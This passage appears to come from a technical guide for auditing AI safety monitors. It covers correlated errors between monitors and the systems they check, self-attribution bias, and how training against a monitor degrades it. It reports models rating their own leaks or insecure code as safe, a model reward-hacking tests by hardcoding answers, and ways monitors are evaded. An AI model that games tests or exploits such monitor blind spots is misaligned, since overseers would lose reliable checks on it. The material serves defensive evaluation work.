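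An auditor needs CAPA when the verdicts have more than two values, or when the developer hasn't yet fixed the threshold and only scores are available. For yes-or-no verdicts at a fixed threshold, CAPA gives the same result as k. CAPA can mislead when systems are unsure. Two identical copies of a tool that always gives the correct option a probability of 51% would have a CAPA of 0, although they would always give the same verdict.

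### Some cases are hard for everyone

A high k doesn't show that two systems share data or a base model. Software engineers ran into this problem in the 1980s with *N-version programming*, in which separate teams write the same program and a vote picks the majority output. The method depends on the versions failing independently.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it. Every program had to pass 200 random tests, and then all of them ran on another million. Six never failed, and even the worst was right 99% of the time. But at least two programs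 failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if failures were independent. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

The common faults appeared at both universities, so contact between classmates does not explain them. For instance, more than one student checked whether three points lie on a straight line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also makes a straight line. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everybody. They did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to correct. They also suggested that testing may remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. That could apply to AI systems too, if developers tune the supervised system and the safety tool on the same public benchmarks.

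Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had shown mathematically why separate work isn't enough. In terms of safety tools, imagine all the tools that developers might build to enforce a certain policy. Let θ be the share of them that would miss a particular request. Two tools picked at random from this population will both miss it with probability θ². Averaged over all requests, this gives:

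joint miss rate = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the joint miss rate we would expect if the tools failed independently. The second is zero only if every request is equally hard. Suppose that each of two tools has a 2% chance of missing an ordinary request and a 62% chance of missing one written in a cipher, and that 10% of requests are in cipher. Each tool then misses 8% of requests overall. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same request 0.64% of the time, but the true rate is 3.9%, and k is 0.44. This is more overlap than in the 1,000-request example, even though these tools share only the policy they enforce.

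The same algebra shows how two tools can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. If the tools come from different populations, the covariance between how hard requests are for one and how hard they are for the other replaces the variance. This covariance is negative when requests that are hard for one tool tend to be easy for the other.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents in place of students. They combined 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting 69 programs passed the entry tests. At least two of the 48 failed together on 429 of the million tests, compared with the 115 expected if programs failed independently. They traced many of the joint failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Redundancy still helped, since a single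 program failed on 387 tests on average, while a group of three that voted failed on 131. So an auditor can't conclude from overlapping failures alone that a second system is useless.

### Separating difficulty from shared lineage

A joint miss does the same harm whether it happens because the input is difficult or because the tool and the supervised system share a lineage, so the joint miss rate needs no correction for the cause. The cause matters when choosing a fix. A new base model may fix a blind spot inherited from the old one, but it probably won't help with a cipher that no model can read.

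One way to separate the two is to *stratify*, which means dividing the requests by difficulty and working out the expected overlap within each group. If the 1,000 requests in the example include 100 in cipher, the results might look like this:

| Group | Requests | System answers | Tool misses | Joint misses expected | Joint misses observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cipher | 100 | 60 | 50 | 30.0 | 36 |
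| Other | 900 | 40 | 30 | 1.3 | 4 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 80 | 31.3 | 40 |

If misses were independent, we would expect 8 joint misses without the groups and 31 with them, so the cipher accounts for 23 of the 32 extra joint misses. The remaining 9 are unlikely to be due to chance, which would produce 40 or more joint misses in only about one in a thousand such tests. Within the groups, k falls to 0.24 for the cipher and 0.08 for the rest.

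The auditor has to define the groups without looking at the two systems' results. Putting the requests that both fail on into a "hard" group would attribute any overlap to difficulty. Language, length and disagreement among human labellers are better criteria, but what is hard for people isn't always hard for models. In *CogGym* (2026), which compares models' judgements with those of participants in psychology experiments, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to match people on the same experiments and fail on the same ones. New groups of people reproduced the original human answers more closely than Gemini did, so these experiments were hard for models in particular.

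Stratifying can also remove the effect the auditor is looking for. If the system and the tool both fail on ciphers because their training data came from the same builder model, an auditor using the table above would attribute the shared failures to difficulty. An unrelated comparison tool helps because it may read the ciphers easily.

Suppose the auditor sets the comparison tool's threshold so that it also misses 80 of the 1,000 requests, and it then misses 30 of the 100 that the system answers. Chance accounts for 8 of the audited tool's 40 joint misses. Another 22 are probably due to difficulty, since the unrelated tool also misses 22 more than expected by chance. The remaining 10 may come from what the audited tool and the system share.

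A difference of 10 is weak evidence with only 100 answered requests. If the audited tool alone missed 16 of them and the comparison tool alone missed 6, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 5% of the time. More answered requests and several comparison tools would strengthen the evidence. If the comparison tool is distantly related to the system, the method will underestimate the effect of shared lineage. All seven of Karne's monitors did worse on the requests that Gemma answered, so most of that pattern can't be due to one monitor's connection to Gemma.

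### How often models make the same mistakes

The largest studies of shared errors use multiple-choice exams, because thousands of results are public. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at questions that both models in a pair had got wrong and counted how often they had picked the same wrong answer:

| Source of the results | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
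|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

On Hugging Face's leaderboard, sharing a company raised two models' agreement by about 7 percentage points, and sharing an architecture raised it by about 8. Agreement also rose by about 5 points if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On Helm, the same increase in accuracy raised agreement by 13 or 14 points, while sharing a company raised it by only 2. A Google model and a model from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

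The random baselines of 13% and 33% are too low for a fair comparison because they assume that every wrong answer is equally likely to be chosen. If one of the three wrong options on a Helm question is never chosen, two unrelated models that pick at random between the other two will agree half the time.

Errors in the answer key can also look like shared mistakes. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, found seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models gave the same answer and the key marked it wrong. In six of them, the key was wrong or more than one answer was correct. These cases were rare in a test of over 12,000 questions, but such errors are concentrated among the questions that both systems appear to miss.

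Goel and colleagues found that models make more similar mistakes as they improve. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and used CAPA to compare each model with others in its group from different developers. Average similarity rose steadily with accuracy. Harder questions showed only slightly more similarity, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, and using a different architecture did not appear to be enough to avoid it. Faulty answer keys could still explain part of the rise, because they cause a growing share of a model's apparent errors as its real errors disappear.

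Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used a better baseline. They ran 38 models on ten benchmarks. For each pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was. On a scale where 0 is chance, the remaining overlap averaged between 0.09 and 0.17, depending on how similar the two models' writing was, so tempting answers don't fully explain the overlap. But the baseline assumes that whether one model gets a question wrong is independent of whether the other does, so some of the remaining overlap could come from both models finding the same questions difficult.

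To measure similarity in writing, the researchers compressed two models' answers to open-ended prompts together and recorded how much space this saved over compressing them separately. Models whose answers shared more patterns tended to make more of the same errors on the benchmarks. An auditor could run this comparison on a vendor's model without knowing its lineage, as long as the model writes text. But the correlation between distance in writing and shared errors is weak, about −0.22, so the comparison can't replace a joint test.

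### Judges that favour similar models

Shared errors distort grading as well. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for scoring others, this method overrated models that were less accurate than the one supplying the key, especially those from the same company, because it counted shared mistakes as correct. It also underrated models that were more accurate than the one supplying the key.

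Goel and colleagues tested whether this favouritism extends beyond a judge's own family. They had 39 models answer 8,707 exam questions in their own words, and nine judges marked each answer right or wrong without seeing the key. The models also answered the same questions in multiple-choice form, which gave their true accuracy and their similarity to each judge. The judge Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Llama-3.1-70B did clearly better on the multiple-choice version, scoring 51% against 41% for Qwen2.5-7B.

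Across all nine judges, models scored higher the more similar they were to the judge, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this correlation is legitimate, because better models resemble good judges more closely and deserve higher scores. After allowing for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, and it was positive for every judge, including those whose own company had made few of the models. A judge from another company may therefore not be neutral, so the auditor should measure how often the judge and the supervised system make the same mistakes.

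Similarity also affects how much a model learns from another model's labels. In a second experiment, Goel and colleagues had small models label training data for larger ones, using 12 model pairs and 15 tasks. The larger models' accuracy rose by 7.4 percentage points on average, and it rose more on tasks where the two models' initial mistakes were less similar (the correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the gap in accuracy). The larger models also gained some knowledge specific to their teachers, correctly answering 42% of the questions that the teacher could answer but a copy of the larger model trained on correct labels could not. This suggests that a builder model passes on more useful knowledge when its weaknesses differ from those of the tool's base model. The experiment did not include a supervised system, so it can't show whether the resulting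 tool would miss different cases from the system it checks.

### How many votes a panel of judges is worth

Developers often use several models as judges and take a majority vote. If the judges' errors overlap, the panel is worth fewer votes than it has members. The correction for several variations of one request also works for judges, and gives the *effective number* of independent votes:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

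where *n* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied it to nine models from seven developers. The judges had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, on 1,000 items that 100 people had each labelled. The average correlation was 0.39, so the effective number was 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. However many judges with this correlation someone adds, it can never exceed 1 ÷ 0.39, about 2.6.

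The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of the items, and its best member was right on 71.8%. A panel of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right on about 94%. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Asking them to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike, and more elaborate ways of combining their votes barely helped.

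Ambiguity doesn't explain the result, although many items were ambiguous and each judge disagreed with the majority of people, which counted as an error, on about a third of them. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the effective number of votes was still only 2.7. It was 2.0 on a separate test in which the judges chose the better of two answers and the panel was right 93% of the time. When Kohli grouped the items by how much people disagreed, this measure of difficulty explained only 7% of the gap between 72% and 94%. By the same formula, panels of ten people would be worth four to six votes.

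*SynthAVE* (2026) found almost the same effective number, 2.6, for a panel of 21 judge configurations that checked labels for online shops. The two studies differ on whether choosing judges from different model families helps:

| | Error correlation, same family | Error correlation, different families | Panel compared with its best judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 0.44 | 0.39 | About equal, or worse |
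| *SynthAVE* | 0.53 | 0.34 | Better |

Some configurations in *SynthAVE* apparently differed only in their prompt, which would make judges within a family unusually alike. In Kohli's panel, each of the three most similar pairs consisted of judges from different companies, and the most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The effective number describes how much averaging reduces random error, not the chance that every judge misses the same case. Two independent judges with the error rate of Kohli's panel would both be wrong on roughly 10% of the items, but all nine of its judges were wrong on 5.1%. In 1985, Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation could capture how the chance of joint failure varies across inputs. If a safety tool lets a request through only when all of its judges approve, the auditor should count how often they all miss the same case.

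### From exam questions to safety decisions

The 42% and 60% agreement rates that Kim and colleagues measured among wrong answers have no equivalent for yes-or-no filters, because two such filters that are both wrong about a request must have given the same answer. The important figure for safety is how often both filters are wrong, which agreement among wrong answers doesn't measure.

An exam's format can also create patterns unrelated to its subject. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) studied which questions models tend to get right or wrong together. Across 24 models, the strongest pattern beyond overall skill was a preference for certain answer letters, and it came mostly from one small model. Within a single model, results on different questions were linked only when the questions shared a random seed or the same worked examples in the prompt. Safety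 tests have no answer letters, but an auditor who runs thousands of requests with one seed and one set of examples could still mistake an effect of the test setup for a real link between failures.

The causes of failure also differ. A model usually fails an exam question because it lacks the knowledge or reasons badly, whereas a supervised system may recognise that a request is harmful and answer it anyway because the wording gets around its training to refuse. A tool with the same knowledge but different training could still catch that request. But attackers can make joint misses more common, because someone who finds a request that gets past both systems can send it repeatedly. The share of joint misses can then be much higher in real attacks than in a test where each request appears once.

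Models also share errors outside multiple-choice exams. When Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well job applicants fitted a position, the errors of models from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked small models open-ended questions that called for rough numerical estimates. The models' average errors on each question had a correlation of about 0.65 after limiting the influence of extreme values, and models from the same family were not noticeably more alike than others. Removing questions with suspect answers made little difference.

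None of these tasks involved deciding whether something is harmful. Karne's experiment did, and Gemma and Llama Guard 3 also failed together there far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. The exam results are a good reason to expect a tool and the system it supervises to share some failures, but the conditional miss rate for a particular pair can't be calculated from them.

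## Testing monitors on the supervised system's own outputs

An auditor can collect harmful requests in advance, but a monitor checks the supervised system's actions, which don't exist until the system runs. Developers often test the monitor instead on a fixed collection of outputs from other models or from people, which is called an *off-policy test*. An *on-policy test* uses outputs that the supervised system has just produced, as in deployment. Off-policy tests require less labeling because the same labels can be reused for every new monitor.

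A monitor that does well on stored examples can do worse in use. The stored failures may be cruder than those of a newer system. If the monitor and the system share a base model, the monitor may overlook the same problems the system does, and a stored collection of other models' failures may not reveal this. Some monitors also read each action within the conversation in which the system took it, and that context can change the verdict even if the action is identical.

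On-policy results can vary widely between models. In *Articulate but Wrong* (2026), ten models updated old code and then judged whether their own versions still behaved like the original. The behaviour had changed in 262 cases, and the models approved 83 of these, a conditional miss rate of 31.7%. Five models missed almost none of their own errors, and the other five missed between 20% and 100%. One model changed the code's behaviour in 65% of cases and caught every change. Another changed it in 42% of cases and caught none, so its joint miss rate was 42%. How often these models made errors did not predict their conditional miss rates.

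### The crossed test

A higher miss rate on new outputs does not prove that a monitor shares a weakness with the system, since new outputs may be harder for any monitor. A crossed test separates the two explanations:

1. Choose at least two supervised systems from different model families, and for each one a monitor with the same base model.
2. Give the systems the same tasks, and have people or an objective check label the outputs.
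3. Have every monitor judge every system's outputs, in the conversation format that the client will use.
4. Put a fixed set of labelled outputs from other sources into the same conversations, and have every monitor judge those too.
5. Compare the related pairs with the unrelated ones.

Suppose that each monitor's threshold gives the same false alarm rate, and that the miss rates are as follows:

| Pair | Related | Stored outputs | System's own outputs | Increase in points |
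|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor A, system A | Yes | 10% | 34% | 24 |
| Monitor B, system B | Yes | 10% | 30% | 20 |
| Monitor A, system B | No | 12% | 18% | 6 |
| Monitor B, system A | No | 8% | 14% | 6 |

The miss rate rises by at least 6 points in every pair, which suggests that the new outputs are harder for both monitors. But it rises by an average of 22 points in the related pairs and only 6 in the unrelated ones. The difference of 16 points is the *interaction*, the part of the result that depends on the pairing. Each average includes each monitor and each system once, so a generally lenient monitor, or a system whose failures are harder for both monitors to catch, raises both averages equally.

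With 200 harmful outputs in each cell, the 95% interval for the interaction is roughly 9 to 23 points, but with 30 it would include zero. Testing only two families also can't establish that lineage is the cause, because these pairs may differ in other ways. Testing more families would make the result more convincing.

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, provide a real table of this kind, though without stored outputs. Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex GPT-5.5 each wrote solutions to 116 programming problems, and each then reviewed and corrected both sets without running the code. The table shows the share of final solutions that passed the tests:

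| Writer | No review | Claude reviews | Codex reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| Codex | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Both Codex's and Claude's solutions passed more often after Claude reviewed them than after Codex did. On average, 90.5% passed after Claude's reviews and 83.6% after Codex's. Whether a model reviewed its own work mattered less, with 87.9% passing after self-review and 86.2% after review by the other model, a difference of four solutions in 232. The experiment measures repair as well as detection, since the reviewers rewrote the code.

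A larger crossed design can show that apparent favouritism is mostly a difference in quality. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten models each chose sets of story elements from a shared list, then rated all ten models' choices without being told which model had made them. Seven of the ten rated their own choices higher on average. Kimi K2.6 rated its own 1.09 points higher on a seven-point scale, but nearly every other judge also ranked Kimi's choices among the best. The average advantage models gave their own choices was 0.003 points after the researchers adjusted for each judge's severity and the quality of the choices, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything similar scores.

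### Self-attribution bias

A model may rate an action as safer or more correct when the conversation presents it as the model's own. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested this in ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They compared three conversation formats:

- **Baseline:** the action appears in a user's message in a new conversation.
- **Previous turn:** the action appears in the model's own earlier turn, and the user then asks for a rating.
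- **Same turn:** the model produces the action and rates it in a single response.

In this study the monitor and the supervised system are the same model, so "on-policy" means that a model rates what it wrote itself.

In the code correctness test, models wrote fixes for real software problems and rated them from 0 to 10. The projects' own tests determined which fixes worked. On-policy, the AUROC was 0.99 in the baseline format, 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format. At 0.89, a model rates a failing fix above a working one in about 11% of pairs, compared with 1% at baseline. Working and failing fixes became harder to tell apart because the ratings of failing fixes rose more.

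In the off-policy test, the AUROC was 0.99 even in the two formats that had lowered it on-policy, so a developer who tested only on stored code would have seen no problem. The comparison is imperfect because Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's fixes in the off-policy test, while GPT-5 rated them in the on-policy test. That change of monitor doesn't explain the on-policy drop from 0.99 to 0.89 between formats.

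The researchers also had models rate both their own code and each other's. The bias was largest when a model rated its own code, and usually much smaller or absent when it rated another's. In the comments on the researchers' post, *Self attribution bias when AI monitors go easy on themselves*, a reader asked for the comparison of own and swapped pairs described above. The plots posted in reply showed little leniency towards a model's own code in the baseline format and clear leniency in the previous-turn format. The reader also noticed that most models rated GPT-5's fixes below those of the much smaller GPT-5-nano. That is surprising if the ratings track quality as closely as the baseline AUROC of 0.99 implies, so that figure may not hold for other code.

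Khullar and colleagues tested judgements of security by planting comments in the code that appeared to come from its maintainers and called for unsafe practices. They kept only the fixes that followed these instructions. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a fix when the conversation presented it as the model's own. All of these fixes were insecure, so the result shows that the model missed more insecure code, but not whether its false alarms changed.

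In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the leak of a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk at baseline, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Such reversals were 5 to 10 times as common as reversals in the other direction. *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, an earlier version of the work, reports that models rated clicking a phishing link as 20% less risky after the researchers made them click it.

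Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason longer before it rated the security of code did not consistently reduce the bias. The bias did weaken in some cases, perhaps because the conversation then looked less like the one in which the model had written the code.

The tasks were short, so the size of the bias in an agent's day-long session is unknown. Off-policy tests can sometimes detect the bias. In 200 stored computer-use scenarios, the models' ratings shifted when the format presented the actions as their own, even though they had not taken them.

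Khullar and colleagues argue that a monitor's leniency towards a copy of itself is not decisive evidence of scheming. Such leniency could look like collusion, but they think a hidden goal is very unlikely to explain their results.

### Does it matter whom the prompt names as the author?

Telling the monitor that another model took the action made little difference in the baseline format. Average ratings stayed within about half a point out of ten whether the prompt named the monitor itself, another model or nobody as the author. The position of the action in the conversation affected the ratings much more.

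Two other studies found that stated authorship does affect models' judgments. Chae and colleagues labelled the same sets of story elements "your own selection" or "another language model", sometimes falsely. All ten judges rated the elements higher under the first label, by an average of about 0.4 points on the seven-point scale. In *Who Flips?* (2026), seven models were more likely to abandon an answer if the prompt said that they had written the opposing argument in an earlier session. The average increase was 7.1 percentage points.

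The ratings in the first two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. A shift of 0.4 points on a scale from 1 to 7 is about 7% of the range, and half a point on a scale from 0 to 10 is 5%. Stated authorship probably has a small effect that is easier to detect when the judgement is a matter of taste. An auditor should leave authorship out of the monitor's prompt, but shouldn't expect this to remove the larger effect of the conversation format.

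### What happens to a threshold set on stored outputs

Suppose a monitor rates the risk of code changes from 0 to 10, and a developer tests it on 100 insecure and 100 safe stored changes:

| Rating | Insecure changes | Safe changes |
|---|---|---|
| 8–10 | 60 | 0 |
| 6–7 | 30 | 5 |
| 4–5 | 7 | 25 |
| 0–3 | 3 | 70 |

The developer flags everything rated 6 or higher, which gives a miss rate of 10% and a false alarm rate of 5%. In use, the monitor rates changes within the agent's own conversation, and the ratings of insecure changes fall by two points. The 30 insecure changes that would have scored 6 or 7 now get through, and the miss rate rises to 40%. The false alarm rate is still 5%, so the staff who handle the flags may not notice that the monitor is missing more.

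Lowering the threshold to 4 brings the miss rate back to 10% but raises the false alarm rate to 30%. If the ratings of safe changes had also fallen by two points, the new threshold would have restored both rates. The on-policy AUROC would then have been as high as before, even though the miss rate had risen at the original threshold, so an auditor needs the on-policy miss rate at the threshold the monitor actually uses.

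Moving the action into a new conversation is a better remedy than adjusting the threshold. Developers may resist because a follow-up question in the same conversation is simpler and can reuse computation the model has already done. The gain may also be small for other kinds of error. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), Song planted 150 errors in 30 programs and documents, which Claude Opus 4.6 had apparently written. When the same model reviewed them, its F1 score was 28.6% in a new conversation and 27.1% in the original one, a difference that could easily be chance. The format may have mattered so little because the model hadn't made the planted errors itself. In Song's *Cross-Context Review* (2026), asking for a second review in the original conversation was worse, with an F1 score of 21.7%.

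Adding a reviewer from an unrelated model helped more. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4, each in a new conversation, together found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two such reviews by Claude. But the mixed pair did not find significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so Song could not tell whether the gain came from combining different models or from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. Separating these explanations would require a crossed test, in which each model reviews errors from both models.

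### Similar effects with different causes

Self-attribution bias is easy to confuse with two other effects. One is a preference for one's own style, which can occur even when a judge sees the text in a new conversation with no author named. It belongs with judges' favour towards similar models and with preference leakage, both covered above. The other is a failure to correct one's own errors when nobody has asked for a review. Each needs a different test:

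| Effect | What the test changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for one's own style | The author of the text | The conversation format and, as far as possible, the quality |
| Self-attribution bias | Whether the action appears as the model's own | The action and the request for a rating |
| Self-correction blind spot | Whether an error is in the model's own response or the user's message | The error, with no request for a rating |

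Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, measured the last of these. Tsui placed the same wrong answer or faulty reasoning either in a user's message or in the model's own response, let the model continue, and checked whether it reached the right answer:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in its own response ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message)

For example, a model that recovers from 80% of errors in a user's message and 28% of those in its own response has a blind spot of 65%. The average across 14 open models without special training in reasoning was 64.5%. These models were often able to correct the errors they left in place. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, and training one model on 5,306 worked examples that often included corrections reduced that model's blind spot by 76%. Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data in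 which answers rarely contain a mistake followed by a correction.

The 64.5% figure comes from errors that Tsui inserted, so it is not a rate for ordinary use. When a user's message contained errors that the models had themselves made and left uncorrected, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models may have lacked the knowledge to correct most of the others, and moving such errors to a new conversation would not help.

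The blind spot and self-attribution bias probably have different causes, so a developer who has fixed one still has to test for the other. Models trained to reason showed little or no blind spot in Tsui's tests, but extra reasoning did not reliably remove self-attribution bias. The blind spot was also large for errors the models had not made, while self-attribution bias was usually weak for other models' actions.

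### When stronger monitors fail at a simple check

In *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026), nine models performed poorly on a check that a 20-line program can do perfectly. The models served as privacy monitors for an AI service shared by many customers. When a customer asked for a personal detail, such as a delivery address, the monitor decided whether the reply was safe to release. In half of the cases, the reply contained another customer's data.

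If the leaked address looks like any other address, a monitor that sees only the reply can do no better than chance. Xu made the task easier by replacing a share λ of the leaked values with something of the wrong kind, such as the blood type "O+" in place of an address. A program that blocks only values of the wrong kind catches a share λ of the leaks and raises no false alarms. Its *balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of leaks it catches and the share of clean replies it passes:

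balanced accuracy = (λ + 1) ÷ 2

This gives 50% when no leak is visible, 75% when half are, and 100% when all are. Xu proves that no monitor can do better from a single reply. When every leak was visible, the nine models averaged 60.9%, and the best reached 70%. Telling seven of them to check whether the value was the right kind for the field raised their average from 58.9% to 83.8%.

Another experiment used only plausible-looking leaks, so the monitors needed something to compare the reply with. One way to get a comparison was to rerun the supervised system on the same request with a different customer's data in the background. If the stated value changes, the first reply may have depended on someone else's data.

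| What the monitor had | Without a comparison rule | With a comparison rule |
|---|---|---|
| The reply alone | 50.5% | 50.4% |
| The reply and a second run | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| The reply and the customer's true value | 68.2% | 100% |

In the top right cell, the models had to predict the value from the second run, and their prediction matched the real value only 1.2% of the time. The near-perfect results required both the right evidence and an explicit rule. The 100% figure comes from six models.

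Capability doesn't seem to explain the failure on visible leaks. Across nine models, the rank correlation between capability and shortfall was only 0.15, though a sample that small can reveal only a strong relationship. All nine received the same short instruction to decide whether the session was "safe to release", with no mention of what to check. In a lineage table, this instruction counts as a shared written policy. Switching to an unrelated or stronger model might therefore not fix the failure, so an auditor should first try a more specific instruction.

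All nine models had poor accuracy, but they may not have missed the same leaks. When nothing in the reply could reveal a leak, Llama 3.1 8B approved 98% of the leaks, while Claude Sonnet 4 blocked 81% of the clean replies. Balanced accuracy doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of error, but Llama would have a far higher joint miss rate.

The task was also artificial. It had 40 kinds of personal detail with only four possible values each, and the monitors had to give most verdicts in about a line of text, which left little room to reason. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, two of the more capable models in the test, are much less capable than current models. A blood type in an address field could be an ordinary mix-up in the customer's own record, but the added instruction told the monitors to treat it as a leak. Some of the improvement may therefore come from telling the monitors what counts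 as a violation rather than what to look at.

The remedy had mixed results when Xu tested whether monitors could detect a system that changes its verdict on a claim to match the user's opinion. With a second run and a comparison rule, balanced accuracy ranged from 50%, which is chance, to 100%, depending on the model. GPT-4o-mini scored at chance, although it had scored in the high nineties on the privacy task.

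A specific rule can also make every monitor that uses it miss the same kind of leak. With a rule to compare only the requested detail, the monitors caught 99.7% of leaks in that detail but only 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the reply. With a rule to compare everything, they caught 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere but also flagged 75.7% of clean replies, because the wording of harmless replies varies from run to run too. An auditor who recommends a narrower rule should add test cases with leaks outside the part it covers.

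## Testing whether training and updates have weakened the tool

An audit result applies to one version of the tool and one version of the supervised system, and developers keep changing both. They may train the system to score well with the tool, tune the tool on the benchmark used to certify it, or update either one for unrelated reasons. Any of these changes can create shared failures that didn't exist at the first audit.

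Take the earlier example, in which the supervised system answered 100 of 1,000 harmful requests and the tool missed 40 of those. Suppose the developer now trains the system with a penalty for every answer the tool flags. The system stops giving 55 of the 60 answers that the tool catches, but it has no reason to stop giving the other 40:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests the system answers | 100 | 45 |
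| Answers the tool catches | 60 | 5 |
| Answers the tool misses | 40 | 40 |
| Conditional miss rate | 40% | 89% |
| Joint miss rate | 4% | 4% |

The tool logs 92% fewer harmful answers, yet just as many reach users as before. The joint miss rate would rise if training also changed some of the caught answers into a form the tool misses.

### Training against one monitor can weaken another

Developers can guard against this by keeping a second monitor out of training and using it only for checks. Aether Research, an AI safety group, tested in 2026 whether such a monitor stays reliable. Its researchers used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on programming problems, rewarding it when its code passed a visible test. The model could pass by solving the problem or by cheating with code that simply returned the answer the test expected.

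In most runs, the researchers subtracted a penalty that grew with one monitor's suspicion score. They had six monitors to choose from. Two were linear probes, which read a model's activations. The other four came from two language models, a weaker one (Claude Haiku 3, with an AUROC of 0.9 on example cheats) and a stronger one (DeepSeek-chat, with 0.99). Each language model served as two monitors, one that read only the code and one that also read Qwen's reasoning. The researchers scored Qwen's output with all six before and after training:

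| Monitor used for the penalty | Effect on the monitors left out of training |
|---|---|
| Stronger language model | Most became better at telling cheating from honest code |
| Weaker language model | The probes became worse |
| Probe | The language-model monitors became much worse, though the estimates are very uncertain |
| None | Most became slightly worse |

The last row shows why a retest needs a control. The monitors lost some accuracy even when no monitor influenced the training, probably because Qwen's code changed as it learned to cheat.

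### Lower scores and lost discrimination

Aether measured a monitor's ability to separate cheating from honest code with *d′* (pronounced "d prime"), the distance between the two average scores in units of their typical spread:

d′ = (average score of cheating code − average score of honest code) ÷ σ

Here σ² is the average of the two groups' variances. If both sets of scores follow a normal distribution, the difference between a random cheating score and a random honest one has a mean of d′ × σ and a standard deviation of √2 × σ. AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive:

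AUROC = Φ(d′ ÷ √2)

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. A d′ of 0 therefore gives an AUROC of 0.5, which is no better than chance.

In one run, the researchers penalised Qwen with the weaker monitor that read both reasoning and code. The d′ of the corresponding stronger monitor, which they had left out of training, fell from 3.75 to 1.25. The formula gives an AUROC of Φ(2.65) = 0.996 before training and Φ(0.88) = 0.81 after, which matches the values Aether reports. The weaker monitors and the probes ended with a d′ of about 0.

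If the scores are normally distributed with equal spreads, and the developer sets the threshold for a 1% false alarm rate, the miss rate is 8% at a d′ of 3.75 and 86% at a d′ of 1.25. Aether presents this run as a case study, so it isn't a typical result.

A monitor's scores for cheating code can also fall without any loss of d′, and this is much easier to repair. Suppose a monitor gives scores from 0 to 10 with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each group, and flags anything above 4.2:

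| | Before training | Both averages fall | The averages converge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, honest code | 3.0 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| Average score, cheating code | 5.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| d′ | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Miss rate at the old threshold | 5% | 66% | 5% |
| False alarm rate at the old threshold | 1% | 0% | 73% |
| Miss rate after resetting the threshold for 1% false alarms | 5% | 5% | 92% |

Lowering the threshold fixes a monitor if both averages have fallen, but no threshold works well if they have converged. An auditor who checked only the miss rate at the old threshold would think the monitor was broken in the first case and sound in the second. A retest should therefore report d′ or AUROC as well as both error rates at the deployed threshold.

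In the case study, the stronger monitor became worse at separating cheating code from honest code (its d′ fell) because it gave honest code higher scores. Across all the runs, lower scores for cheating code seemed more common than lower d′ among monitors left out of training, so a new threshold might make many of them useful again. The researchers aren't sure how much weight this pattern deserves. Resetting a threshold requires newly labelled outputs from the trained system.

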